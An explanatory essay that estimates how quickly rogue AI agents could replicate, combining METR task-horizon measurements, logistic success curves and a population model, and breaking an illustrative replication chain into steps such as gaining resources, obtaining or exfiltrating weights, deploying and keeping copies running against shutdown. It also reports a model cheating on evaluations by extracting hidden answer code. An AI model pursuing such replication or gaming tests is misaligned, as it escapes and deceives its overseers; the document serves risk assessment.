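# Estimating how fast rogue AI agents could replicate from measured task horizons

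## What a task horizon measures and what a population model needs

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, write files and operate other programs. A rogue agent is one that works outside the control of the people responsible for it, and it might set up more running copies of itself. If each copy can make more copies, their number can grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how long one running copy takes to produce another. Few evaluations have timed this. Evaluators have far more data on the task horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. This is why one might try to estimate the speed of replication from the horizon.

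An agent's task horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. That figure comes from tasks other than replication, and it doesn't determine how long the agent would take to copy itself. The agent might need well under an hour if replication would take a skilled person an hour or two, but it might fail several times and need days if replication would take a person a week.

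### How METR measures a horizon

A task horizon is based on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks while being timed. On many of the longer tasks, they earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the human completion times, excluding failed attempts. One very slow person distorts this mean less than an ordinary average.

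The researchers had no usable human times for 21 tasks and estimated them. This gap has since widened for long tasks. METR (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks in January and reported measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The people whose times set this scale know their trade but are new to the particular job. On a handful of issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it; one repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A human hour on this scale is therefore an hour of a competent newcomer's work. Anyone who estimates how long a replication step takes by asking an engineer who does it every day will probably guess too low.

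Then the agents attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues gave each agent about eight runs at every task, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current results, describes six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, a run passes when it meets a threshold based on human performance.

Applying task horizons to replication also requires deciding what counts as one task. METR wants a task to be a coherent piece of work that cannot be trivially split into independent parts. On this view, solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Replication probably falls between a single long task and a series of separate ones, since its later steps depend on the earlier ones but some of them resemble separate jobs.

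### The curve, its slope and the 80% horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to the results, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. It relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length, so that going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten to twenty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve in its plainest form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

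Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human hours, h is the agent's horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the ratio t/h is 1 and p is one half for any slope, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (successes per failure) by 2^β, so the odds halve when the slope is 1 and shrink by about a third when it is 0.6. METR's published fit uses logarithms to base 2, so anyone reusing it has to divide its coefficient by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) and reverse the sign to get β, as Zhao notes.

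Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any success rate one likes:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.77 and 1.

The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is flatter, but a test by METR shows why it should be treated with caution. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit these failures only by flattening everywhere. METR refitted the curve after marking every task under 15 minutes as a success. This hypothetical agent was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The original 80% horizon must therefore have been a little over one hour, which implies a slope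 near 0.6. In a note on common misreadings, a METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper points out more generally that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

The formula gives these chances of success for two agents with the same 12-hour horizon:

| Length of task (human hours) | Slope 1 | Slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 82% |
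| 3 | 80% | 70% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 24 | 33% | 40% |
| 48 | 20% | 30% |

The agent with the steeper curve is the more dangerous of the two if replication is a three-hour task, but the less dangerous if it is a 48-hour task. Estimating replication time therefore requires the slope as well as the horizon.

An even chance of success on 12-hour tasks could also mean either that the agent passes half its runs on every task, or that it always passes half of the tasks and never passes the others. According to METR, the truth is in between. GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It passed every run on about a third of them, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The difference matters a lot for replication, because trying again can help an agent that failed through bad luck but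 mostly won't help one that lacks a necessary skill.

The curve compares short tasks with long ones and does not follow an agent through a single task. Zhao proves, within a standard model of survival times, that a curve with a slope below 1 is compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays level or rises during a task. Any claim about which part of a long replication attempt is riskiest needs other evidence, such as repeated runs of the same task.

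### Difficulty and duration

METR explains on its results page that the horizon is "a measure of the difficulty of a task", not the time for which an agent can act on its own. In the note, the paper's author describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

The same point holds for people. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to their own human contractors, whom they paid for up to eight hours per task, and got a horizon of about an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. Even taken at face value, it doesn't mean that a contractor stops working after 90 minutes.

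According to METR's page, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, often write code in one go where a person would revise it, and look fewer things up. METR gives no exact times because they vary greatly with the agent's set-up and the company hosting the model.

Newer benchmarks do report some clock times. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave agents three hours for long tasks at a command line. The median successful run took 57 minutes across all models and 24 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. A model can be slow because it takes many steps or because each step takes a long time, and the benchmark's analysis separates the two.

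METR's rule of thumb fails on some kinds of work. On the 153 everyday web tasks of *ClawBench* (2026), the median run lasted 266 seconds for humans, 593 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 621 for Qwen 3.5, so both agents took more than twice as long as people. To estimate how long a replication would take if it involved both command-line and website work, a model would need a separate speed for each.

Long running time is poor evidence of ability. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work, from about a minute to several days. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with classifiable transcripts, the agent explicitly slept after appearing to finish. Errors also lengthen runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

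METR's "several times faster" also covers only successful runs, and a replicating agent spends time on failures too, though how much is less clear. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of image analysis in biology, runs with very poor results took a median of 21 minutes and good ones 10. Among runs of the same task, time and result had no consistent relation, so the gap is probably due to hard tasks being both slower and more prone to failure. In *ClawBench*, Sonnet's failed runs were shorter than its passes (540 seconds against 698). For a single fixed job like replication, assuming that failures last about as long as successes seems a fair starting point, though measuring both would be better where possible.

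### What a population model needs

A population model tracks how many members a population has as new ones are added and existing ones disappear. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) build one for AI systems in *Ecology of AI Agents*, which they present as a toy theory, not a source of precise predictions. Their definition of a member is useful even if one rejects the rest of the theory. A system counts as a member when it is running and can help add more systems. Copying a model's files or obtaining a machine does not by itself add a member, and a controlling agent and its subagents together count as one.

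The replication chain is the full series of steps from one running agent to a second agent that can itself replicate. A copy that starts up but cannot repeat the process does not complete the chain.

In the version of the model where agents work independently, four quantities determine how the population changes: the chance that an attempt succeeds, the average number of members a success adds, the average duration of an attempt, and the share of members lost during that time. The population grows if the chance of success multiplied by the number added exceeds the share lost. A task horizon helps estimate the chance of success, through the curve. It helps estimate the duration only after someone converts human hours into clock time, which is the real time the agent, its machines and outside parties take to do their work. It gives no information about how many copies a success can support,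 or about losses, which depend on who is looking for the copies and how fast they act.

Such models involve three kinds of duration, and confusing them can change an estimate by a factor of several. Attempt time is the average clock time of one try at the chain, whether it succeeds or fails. Replication time is the average time from when a copy starts to replicate until it has its first working copy, including failed attempts. Suppose an attempt takes two hours and one in four succeeds. If the agent retries immediately and its chances stay the same, it needs four attempts on average, so its replication time is eight hours.

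Doubling time is how long the whole population of running copies takes to double. In this example, it doesn't have to be eight hours. Some copies succeed on their first attempt, so their offspring start early and growth speeds up. Losses slow growth, and if defenders shut copies down after less than eight hours on average, the population shrinks and has no doubling time.

In this field, "doubling time" can also refer to the growth of task horizons. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, report from METR's data that the horizons of leading agents have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. This figure measures how fast new models improve. A population of copies of one existing model could double many times in that period, or never double at all.

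Getting from a horizon to a growth rate takes six steps:

1. List the steps of the replication chain and estimate the human hours for each.
2. Choose a horizon, with its slope, that fits this kind of work.
3. Compute the chance that one attempt completes the whole chain.
4. Allow for failed attempts and retries.
5. Convert human hours to clock time, including waits that a more capable agent cannot shorten, such as file transfers. This gives the attempt time and, with the retries, the replication time.
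6. Combine the replication time, its spread and the losses into a growth rate.

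## Listing the steps of one replication and their length in human hours

### What counts as a copy

An estimate of replication time depends on what counts as a finished copy. Crawley and Tanaka use a strict standard, under which a copy counts only once it is running and can help add more copies. Their definition draws partly on models of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. These models distinguish a computer that an attacker has only broken into from one that is connected to the rest of the network.

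Crawley and Tanaka's definition is in one respect broader than the usual meaning of replication, which is starting a system that wasn't running before. A new member doesn't have to be an exact copy of its parent, and it can be an AI system that was already running when the population recruited it. They give as an example the 2026 incident in which agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Recruitment needs no new machine or model, so it involves different work from starting a new system, and probably less.

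Looser definitions of replication lead to much shorter estimates. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) gave eight models five self-replication tasks each, and the models completed 26 of the 40. In the easiest task, the agent copies its own program within the same folder. In another, it starts a new process on the same computer, and a harmless command is enough to pass. In the most demanding copying task, the agent must place the program in a neighbouring container (an isolated environment on the same test network) and report its location, but doesn't have to run it there. An agent could pass all five tasks without adding a member in Crawley and Tanaka's sense.

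A study's test can also be looser than its definition. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, including weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. In its load-balancing test, however, the agent already had access to a cluster of computers and passed the replication stage by instructing the cluster to start at least one more replica. Nine of the 13 model set-ups in the main results did so in all ten trials. The test suits its purpose of finding out whether agents replicate more than a job requires, but the agent never has to find a machine or a model.

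A skilled person could probably do the same in a few minutes. Anyone who treated those minutes as the length of the whole replication chain would conclude that even a weak agent could replicate quickly and succeed almost every time.

The strict definition is harder to test because someone has to check whether the copy can make another copy. Raizada and colleagues limited each task to a single generation.

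### The chain and its routes

A chain that meets the strict definition involves five broad kinds of work:

1. Gain resources: somewhere for the new copy to run, and the access or money this requires.
2. Obtain a model: either the weights themselves or access to a model that someone else runs.
3. Deploy it: connect the model to the software, tools and memory that make it an agent.
4. Verify it: check that the new agent works and can begin the chain itself.
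5. Keep it running: deal with faults, running costs and attempts to shut it down.

Crawley and Tanaka describe a similar sequence, which starts with identifying an opportunity and ends with checking that the new member is operational.

Keeping a copy running has no natural end, so it has no fixed length in human hours. Some of the work, such as setting up the copy to survive a fault, happens once and can count as deployment. The rest is upkeep, which affects the loss rate (the share of running copies removed per unit of time) and takes up time the copy could spend replicating.

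The amount of work in each step depends on the route the agent takes. It might use someone else's access to a model, run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), or move its own weights to another machine. It might also pay for computing power with any of these routes.

| Route | Resources to gain | Obtaining the model | Deployment | What can stop the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
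| Someone else's model access | Access to an account and a modest computer | No weights needed | Agent software only | The owner or provider withdraws access |
| Open-weight model | A machine that can run the model | Download public files | Model and agent software | The machine becomes unavailable |
| The agent's own weights | A machine that can run the model | Copy the weights from wherever they are | Model and agent software | The machine becomes unavailable |
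| Paying for compute | Money and an account with a supplier | As in the other routes | As in the other routes | Money runs out or the supplier closes the account |

Using someone else's access has the fewest steps, because the agent doesn't need to run a model itself. But the copy then depends on an account that its owner can cancel at any time. This route may therefore have a short replication time and a high loss rate.

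A copy that runs on an open-weight model may differ in ability from its parent. If the original agent uses a stronger closed model, its copies will probably fail more often when they try to replicate, and an estimate based on the original's task horizon will overstate how fast every later generation replicates. Crawley and Tanaka's equations avoid this problem by assuming that the mix of members stays the same as the population grows.

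An agent that moves its own weights keeps its abilities. For a closed model, getting the weights out of the developer's systems could be the hardest step, but it may only have to succeed once, because each later copy has the weights and can pass them on. Crawley and Tanaka allow for something similar in their model of collaborating agents, where members may get past a shared barrier together and then set up new members in parallel.

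It makes sense to list the human hours for the first copy separately from those for later copies, because the difficulty of the first copy affects whether a population starts, and the length of the repeated chain of steps affects how fast it grows.

### Assigning human hours to the steps

The most direct way to find the human hours for a step is to time people doing it. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, people worked in the same software environment as the agents, and the researchers recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. For replication, evaluators would need laboratory versions of some steps, since they can't pay contractors to take over other people's machines.

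Kwa and colleagues calculated task lengths only from people's successful attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as boredom. But people often succeeded less than half the time on longer tasks, so the lengths of these tasks may be underestimates.

Short tasks have the opposite problem. The researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Someone who divided a replication chain into many ten-minute steps, timed each one and added up the results would count this overhead at every step.

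Asking experts to estimate task lengths is cheaper. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the task lengths in METR's suite of 228 tasks are expert estimates, used where valid measurements were missing. Two other benchmarks indicate roughly how accurate such estimates are.

A finance professional estimated that the tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, would take an average of 12.5 hours each. The analysts who did the tasks took over 18 hours on average, and up to 35. The estimates assumed efficient work with familiar methods, but the analysts had to follow criteria set by others and sometimes produce extras such as slides.

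In *APEX-Agents* (2026), by contrast, experts from consulting, banking and law overestimated how long tasks would take. They estimated an average of 1.70 hours for 96 tasks, 24% more than the 1.37 hours needed by colleagues who hadn't worked on those tasks before. The paper gives 33%, apparently because it compares the measured time with the 1.82-hour average estimate for the whole benchmark.

Neither average was off by much more than a factor of 1.5, which is tolerable for a rough estimate of replication time. However, averages over many tasks hide larger errors on individual tasks, and a replication chain has only a few steps.

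Whether the expert has a newcomer or an insider in mind probably matters more. If the 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's contractors and its maintainers applied to replication, a chain that takes 8 hours for an engineer who runs such systems every day would take a newcomer 40 to 144 hours. The same factor might not apply to every step, though, because Kwa and colleagues suspect that estimates based on insiders' times are especially low for easier tasks.

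One can also estimate a step's length from a similar task whose length is known. Kwa and colleagues did this for some tasks that had no successful human attempts. *Think Fast* (2026) takes a similar approach. People made 733 attempts at problems from 12 families of benchmarks, and the 495 correct ones serve as reference points for estimating task times.

Matching works only if the two tasks require a similar standard of result. Kwa and colleagues give configuring a common open-source package as an example of a 10-minute task. By contrast, in a November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimates that an expert software engineer would need more than 20 hours to set up inference (running a trained model to produce output) that is robust to hardware failures. That task is hypothetical, and METR did not time anyone doing it.

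Both figures could be relevant to deployment. A quick set-up might be enough for a copy that only needs to last until it has made another, while one that has to run for months might need something closer to METR's example. Anyone who assumes the quick set-up should also assume that more copies will break down.

Errors in estimated human hours matter more for some steps than for others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and used the models' successes and failures to estimate each task's difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rose with the logarithm of human time over most of the remaining range. It therefore rose much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. If replication tasks behave similarly, a step that takes a person 25 minutes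 has nearly the same chance of success as one that takes 5, so evaluators with limited time should concentrate on the steps that take hours.

### When several steps make one long task

The sum of the human hours is the total amount of work, but not necessarily the length of one task, because METR doesn't count work that splits easily into independent parts as a single long task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

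The steps of a replication chain mostly have to happen in order, since an agent can't deploy a model before it has somewhere to run it, but they can still be separate tasks. A useful test is whether a new engineer could take over between two steps with only the results so far, such as a working machine and a set of model files. If so, the steps are more like separate tasks. If the engineer would also need to know which approaches had failed and why, it is better to treat the steps as one task.

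The same test applies within a step. Searching a thousand offers for a suitable machine might take a person many hours, but each offer is a separate short task. Entering the total as a single long task would make the step look much harder than it is. The repetitions still add clock time, and they lower the chance of success if the agent has to get every one right.

An 8-hour chain could be one 8-hour task, four 2-hour tasks or something in between. The list should record how long each step takes and how the steps depend on each other.

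### Earning money

If an agent pays for its computing power, earning the money may take longer than all the technical steps together. In its 2024 threat model for rogue replication, METR defines the danger as AI systems that can evade shutdown and can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently. Neither of the two replication tests described above covers earning money. Raizada and colleagues consider acquiring compute central to the more persistent forms of replication, but they left it out because financial access and outside purchases are complex to simulate.

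The time needed to save for another copy depends on how much the agent earns beyond its own costs. If a copy earns w dollars an hour, costs c dollars an hour to run and needs S dollars to start another copy, then:

saving time = S / (w − c)

As an invented example, suppose a copy costs $10 an hour to run and has to save a week's running costs, $1,680, before it can start another. If it earns $12 an hour, it saves $2 an hour and needs 840 hours, or 35 days. If it earns $30 an hour, it needs three and a half days. If it earns $10 an hour or less, it never saves enough, however good it is at the technical steps.

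These are hours of clock time, so the work itself could still be easy. An agent that earns its income from one-hour jobs needs to be able to do one-hour jobs, even if saving enough takes weeks. The model should therefore use the length of a typical job to estimate how hard it is to earn the money, and the saving time to estimate how long it takes.

Hours measured in a test environment where nobody is trying to stop the worker could be too low for this step, though. METR points out that a rogue agent might have to avoid detection by law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams, which was one reason it considered rogue replication very unlikely in the six months after its November 2025 report.

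### A running example

An invented chain of four successive steps makes the calculations easier to follow. The steps are gaining resources, obtaining a model, deploying it and verifying it. Each takes 2 human hours, for a total of 8. The agent doesn't have to earn money first, and upkeep affects the calculation only through the loss rate.

This chain is illustrative, and real steps would differ in length. If deployment had to meet the standard in METR's inference example, it would take over 20 hours instead of 2, and the whole chain would take more than 26. If an evaluator supplied the machine and the model and counted a copy as soon as it started, only the 2 hours of deployment would remain.

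## Choosing a horizon that fits replication tasks

Every step in the example chain would take a human 2 hours, which is well within the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. However, METR measured that horizon on self-contained software tasks, with nobody trying to stop the agent. Deploying a model is similar to those tasks, but gaining resources may mean filling in web forms, dealing with suppliers and getting past people whose job is to catch fraud. Agents may be much worse at these things than at programming.

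### The latest software horizons

Even for software, the 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally, partly because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long those take people. The upper end is high because a suite can set an upper limit on an agent's ability only if the agent fails enough of its tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

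The next model to lead METR's chart, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. When METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so the true value could be 17 hours or 100.

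OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways and doesn't consider any of the results robust.

| Model and scoring | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
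| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The strict count seems the best starting point for replication. An agent that finds a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, and a real deployment has no answer to find. The strict count could still underestimate the horizon, since an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. METR judged overall that Sol is not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, which makes a horizon of about 12 hours more believable than one of 270 hours.

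These wide intervals affect a replication estimate less when the steps are shorter, so METR's inability to measure the top of the range also matters less. With a slope of 0.6, a horizon of 5.3 hours gives a 64% chance of completing a 2-hour step, and a horizon of 66 hours gives 89%. For a 20-hour step, the same horizons give 31% and 67%.

METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider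 any of the designs useful.

A horizon from the extended tests should be better for long steps, but combining it with older values in one estimate is risky because the set of tasks affects the result. An apparent difference between two models might only reflect the different suites they were tested on.

### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates horizons for other kinds of work without running new experiments. It uses nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some indication of how long the tasks take people, and finds the horizon that best reproduces each model's scores.

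Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. In those cases, the researchers assumed the average slope from METR's software tasks, about 0.6 on their base-2 scale, or 0.87 in the formula used here. On the software tasks themselves, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the original method's, and usually within 25%.

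As of early to mid 2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons for visual computer use, or operating websites and desktop programs as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held, an agent with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use.

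The exact ratio is uncertain. OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, had only overall scores. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which developers may have since reduced. But poor clicking might not explain the similar results on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents could read the structure of a page directly. METR found that computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as software horizons, which would have kept the ratio roughly the same. The ratio is probably best used as a pessimistic case for steps that an agent can only do through a visual interface, and left out where the agent can use a command line.

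A time horizon isn't meaningful for some kinds of work, because a task's length doesn't predict well whether a model can do it. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, and the price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether a model could do it. The same might be true of a replication step if most of the time a human would need for it goes to something long but not difficult, such as reading many similar offers. In that case, it is better to measure the agent's success rate on the step directly.

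The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured horizons for cybersecurity, which could be relevant if an agent gains resources by breaking into systems. The headline figures in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* are 80% horizons, so they look much shorter than METR's usual 50% horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Multiplying by 4^(1/β) gives a 50% horizon of about an hour if the slope β is 1, or about 2 hours 40 minutes if β is 0.6.

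AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and uses simple agent software. Both choices shorten the horizons. AISI made them deliberately, because without the token limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so its suite has the same problem as METR's.

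The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research tested models on offensive security tasks, which allows a more direct comparison with the software figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 3 hours on these tasks with a budget of two million tokens. That is a quarter of METR's software figure for the same model. Some of the gap may be due to the token budget, since METR has allowed some models far more.

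### Messy and opposed work

Benchmark tasks also differ from real work within the same domain. Kwa and colleagues list several differences themselves, and Witkin quotes their list in *Against the METR graph* as part of a broader criticism. A program can score every benchmark task. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

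Some replication steps fit this description. A deployed model either responds or it doesn't, and an agent that makes a mistake while setting it up can usually try something else. Gaining resources is different, because suppliers and defenders react to what the agent does, money can run out, and one mistake could get an account closed. Witkin thinks the benchmark is almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or pose existential risks. Even if that is right, the benchmark can still be informative about setting up software, which is close to what it tests.

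OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest how large the gap might be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting the logistic curve through the middle of each band gives a slope of about 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The fit is rough because it uses only two points, but these horizons are well below the benchmark figures.

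Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code for inference and serving. The low figure suggests that agents may struggle with deployment, though writing such code for a leading AI company is probably much harder than installing an existing package.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. He estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. But Naam extrapolates those estimates from a general index of model ability, so the ratios don't compare two measurements of the same agent.

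A large part of the gap could also arise because METR times its tasks on newcomers, while a company may measure its internal tasks in its own experts' hours. If the 5- to 18-fold difference in completion time between METR's contractors and its maintainers applied at OpenAI, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about 2- to 7-fold.

An estimate of replication time should therefore measure the steps and the horizon on the same scale. If a step's length is given in a newcomer's hours, the horizon should be reduced only by the remaining factor of 2 to 7. Dividing the horizon by 33 would count the newcomer's extra time twice.

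Nobody at OpenAI or Google was trying to stop these agents, so the gap could be larger when someone is. AISI's simulated corporate networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack, also have no active defenders, and AISI says its evidence doesn't show how well these abilities would work against defended, real-world systems.

### How METR linked horizons to rogue replication

METR has already used horizons to judge whether rogue replication is likely. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then asked how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months if the existing trend continued.

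The researchers resampled their data to get a range of possible current horizons and growth rates, which they used to project future horizons. They also allowed for OpenAI possibly having similarly capable models in internal use before the release. For each future date, they took the 97.5th percentile of the projections as a worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because other reasonable methods would give different answers, they relied on a looser upper bound of 20 hours.

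METR considered that level too low for rogue replication. Agents would probably fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as METR's example of robust inference. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter than the 50% horizon, so agents would also fail over a fifth of the time on much shorter tasks. Agents also tended to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A rogue agent would need to be more reliable than this to keep its resources against opposition.

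If replication is as short as the example chain, task length can't be the main reason for METR's conclusion. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would probably complete an ordinary 8-hour software task. Messy conditions and opposition would have to cut its horizon by a factor of more than 2.5 for its chance of success to fall below half. METR doesn't quantify this reduction. Its definition of rogue replication also includes maintaining and defending resources, which a population model counts mostly as part of the loss rate. An agent could be good at making copies and still fail METR's test because it cannot keep them running.

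The judgement covered only six months, and horizons have since reached the range it was meant to exclude. The horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is above METR's worst case for April 2026, although METR made that forecast for OpenAI's models. Even on the strict count, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol extends to 40 hours. METR's argument that a horizon below 20 hours made replication unlikely is therefore no longer enough to rule out replication by the latest models.

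These models may still be unable to replicate. METR judged a 20-hour horizon to be too short, but that doesn't establish how long a horizon is needed. The arguments about reliability and opposition may also still hold, but a short horizon is no longer available as further evidence against replication. A population model would also need numerical estimates of reliability and opposition.

### One horizon per step

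A practical way to do this is to give each step its own horizon and record every adjustment:

1. Start with the software horizon and slope of the model that will do the step.
2. If someone has measured that model on more similar work, use that horizon instead, converted to 50% if necessary.
3. If the step is messier than the test, or someone may oppose it, divide the horizon by a stated factor and give the reason. Don't divide again for a difference that the measurement already includes.
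4. Choose a lower value to test how much the answer depends on this judgement.

The starting horizon should be for the agent that does the work, including its software. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated horizon of under an hour when run with OpenAI's Codex software instead of METR's own, although METR couldn't run exactly the same tasks. A copy with poorly chosen software might therefore be much less capable than its parent, even with the same weights.

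If the copies use an open-weight model with no measured horizon, the horizon of an older leading model may be a better substitute than that of the newest one. In tests of models released between January and September 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cybersecurity, and it has since found a narrower gap.

Horizon values are often missing. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without one, and METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks in its September evaluation. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A difference of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The rule can help estimate a missing horizon between two measured models, but it is much less reliable above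 16 hours, where METR has no sound measurements to check it against.

For the example chain, suppose that Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour software horizon and a slope of 0.6, that it does every step, and that the new copy uses public model files.

| Step | Adjustment | Horizon used | Lower value to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain resources | Divide by 4 for outside parties and opposition | 3 hours | 18 minutes, if the agent has to use visual interfaces |
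| Obtain a model | None, since the files are public | 12 hours | 3 hours, if access is difficult |
| Deploy it | None, since a basic set-up is enough | 12 hours | 3 hours, if the machine is unfamiliar or faulty |
| Verify it | None, since the agent can test the copy directly | 12 hours | 3 hours, if faults are hard to detect |

The factor of 4 is a judgement. It matches the ratio between Opus 4.6's software and security horizons, and it falls within the 2- to 7-fold gap that might remain between benchmarks and real work. Neither comparison involves an agent trying to replicate while others try to stop it, so the true factor could be much larger.

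The four horizons also all start from the same value, 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If that value is too high, so are all four horizons, and a pessimistic estimate should lower them together. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the model's interval, would lower the horizon for gaining resources to about 80 minutes and the other three to 5.3 hours.

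## Computing the chance of completing the whole chain

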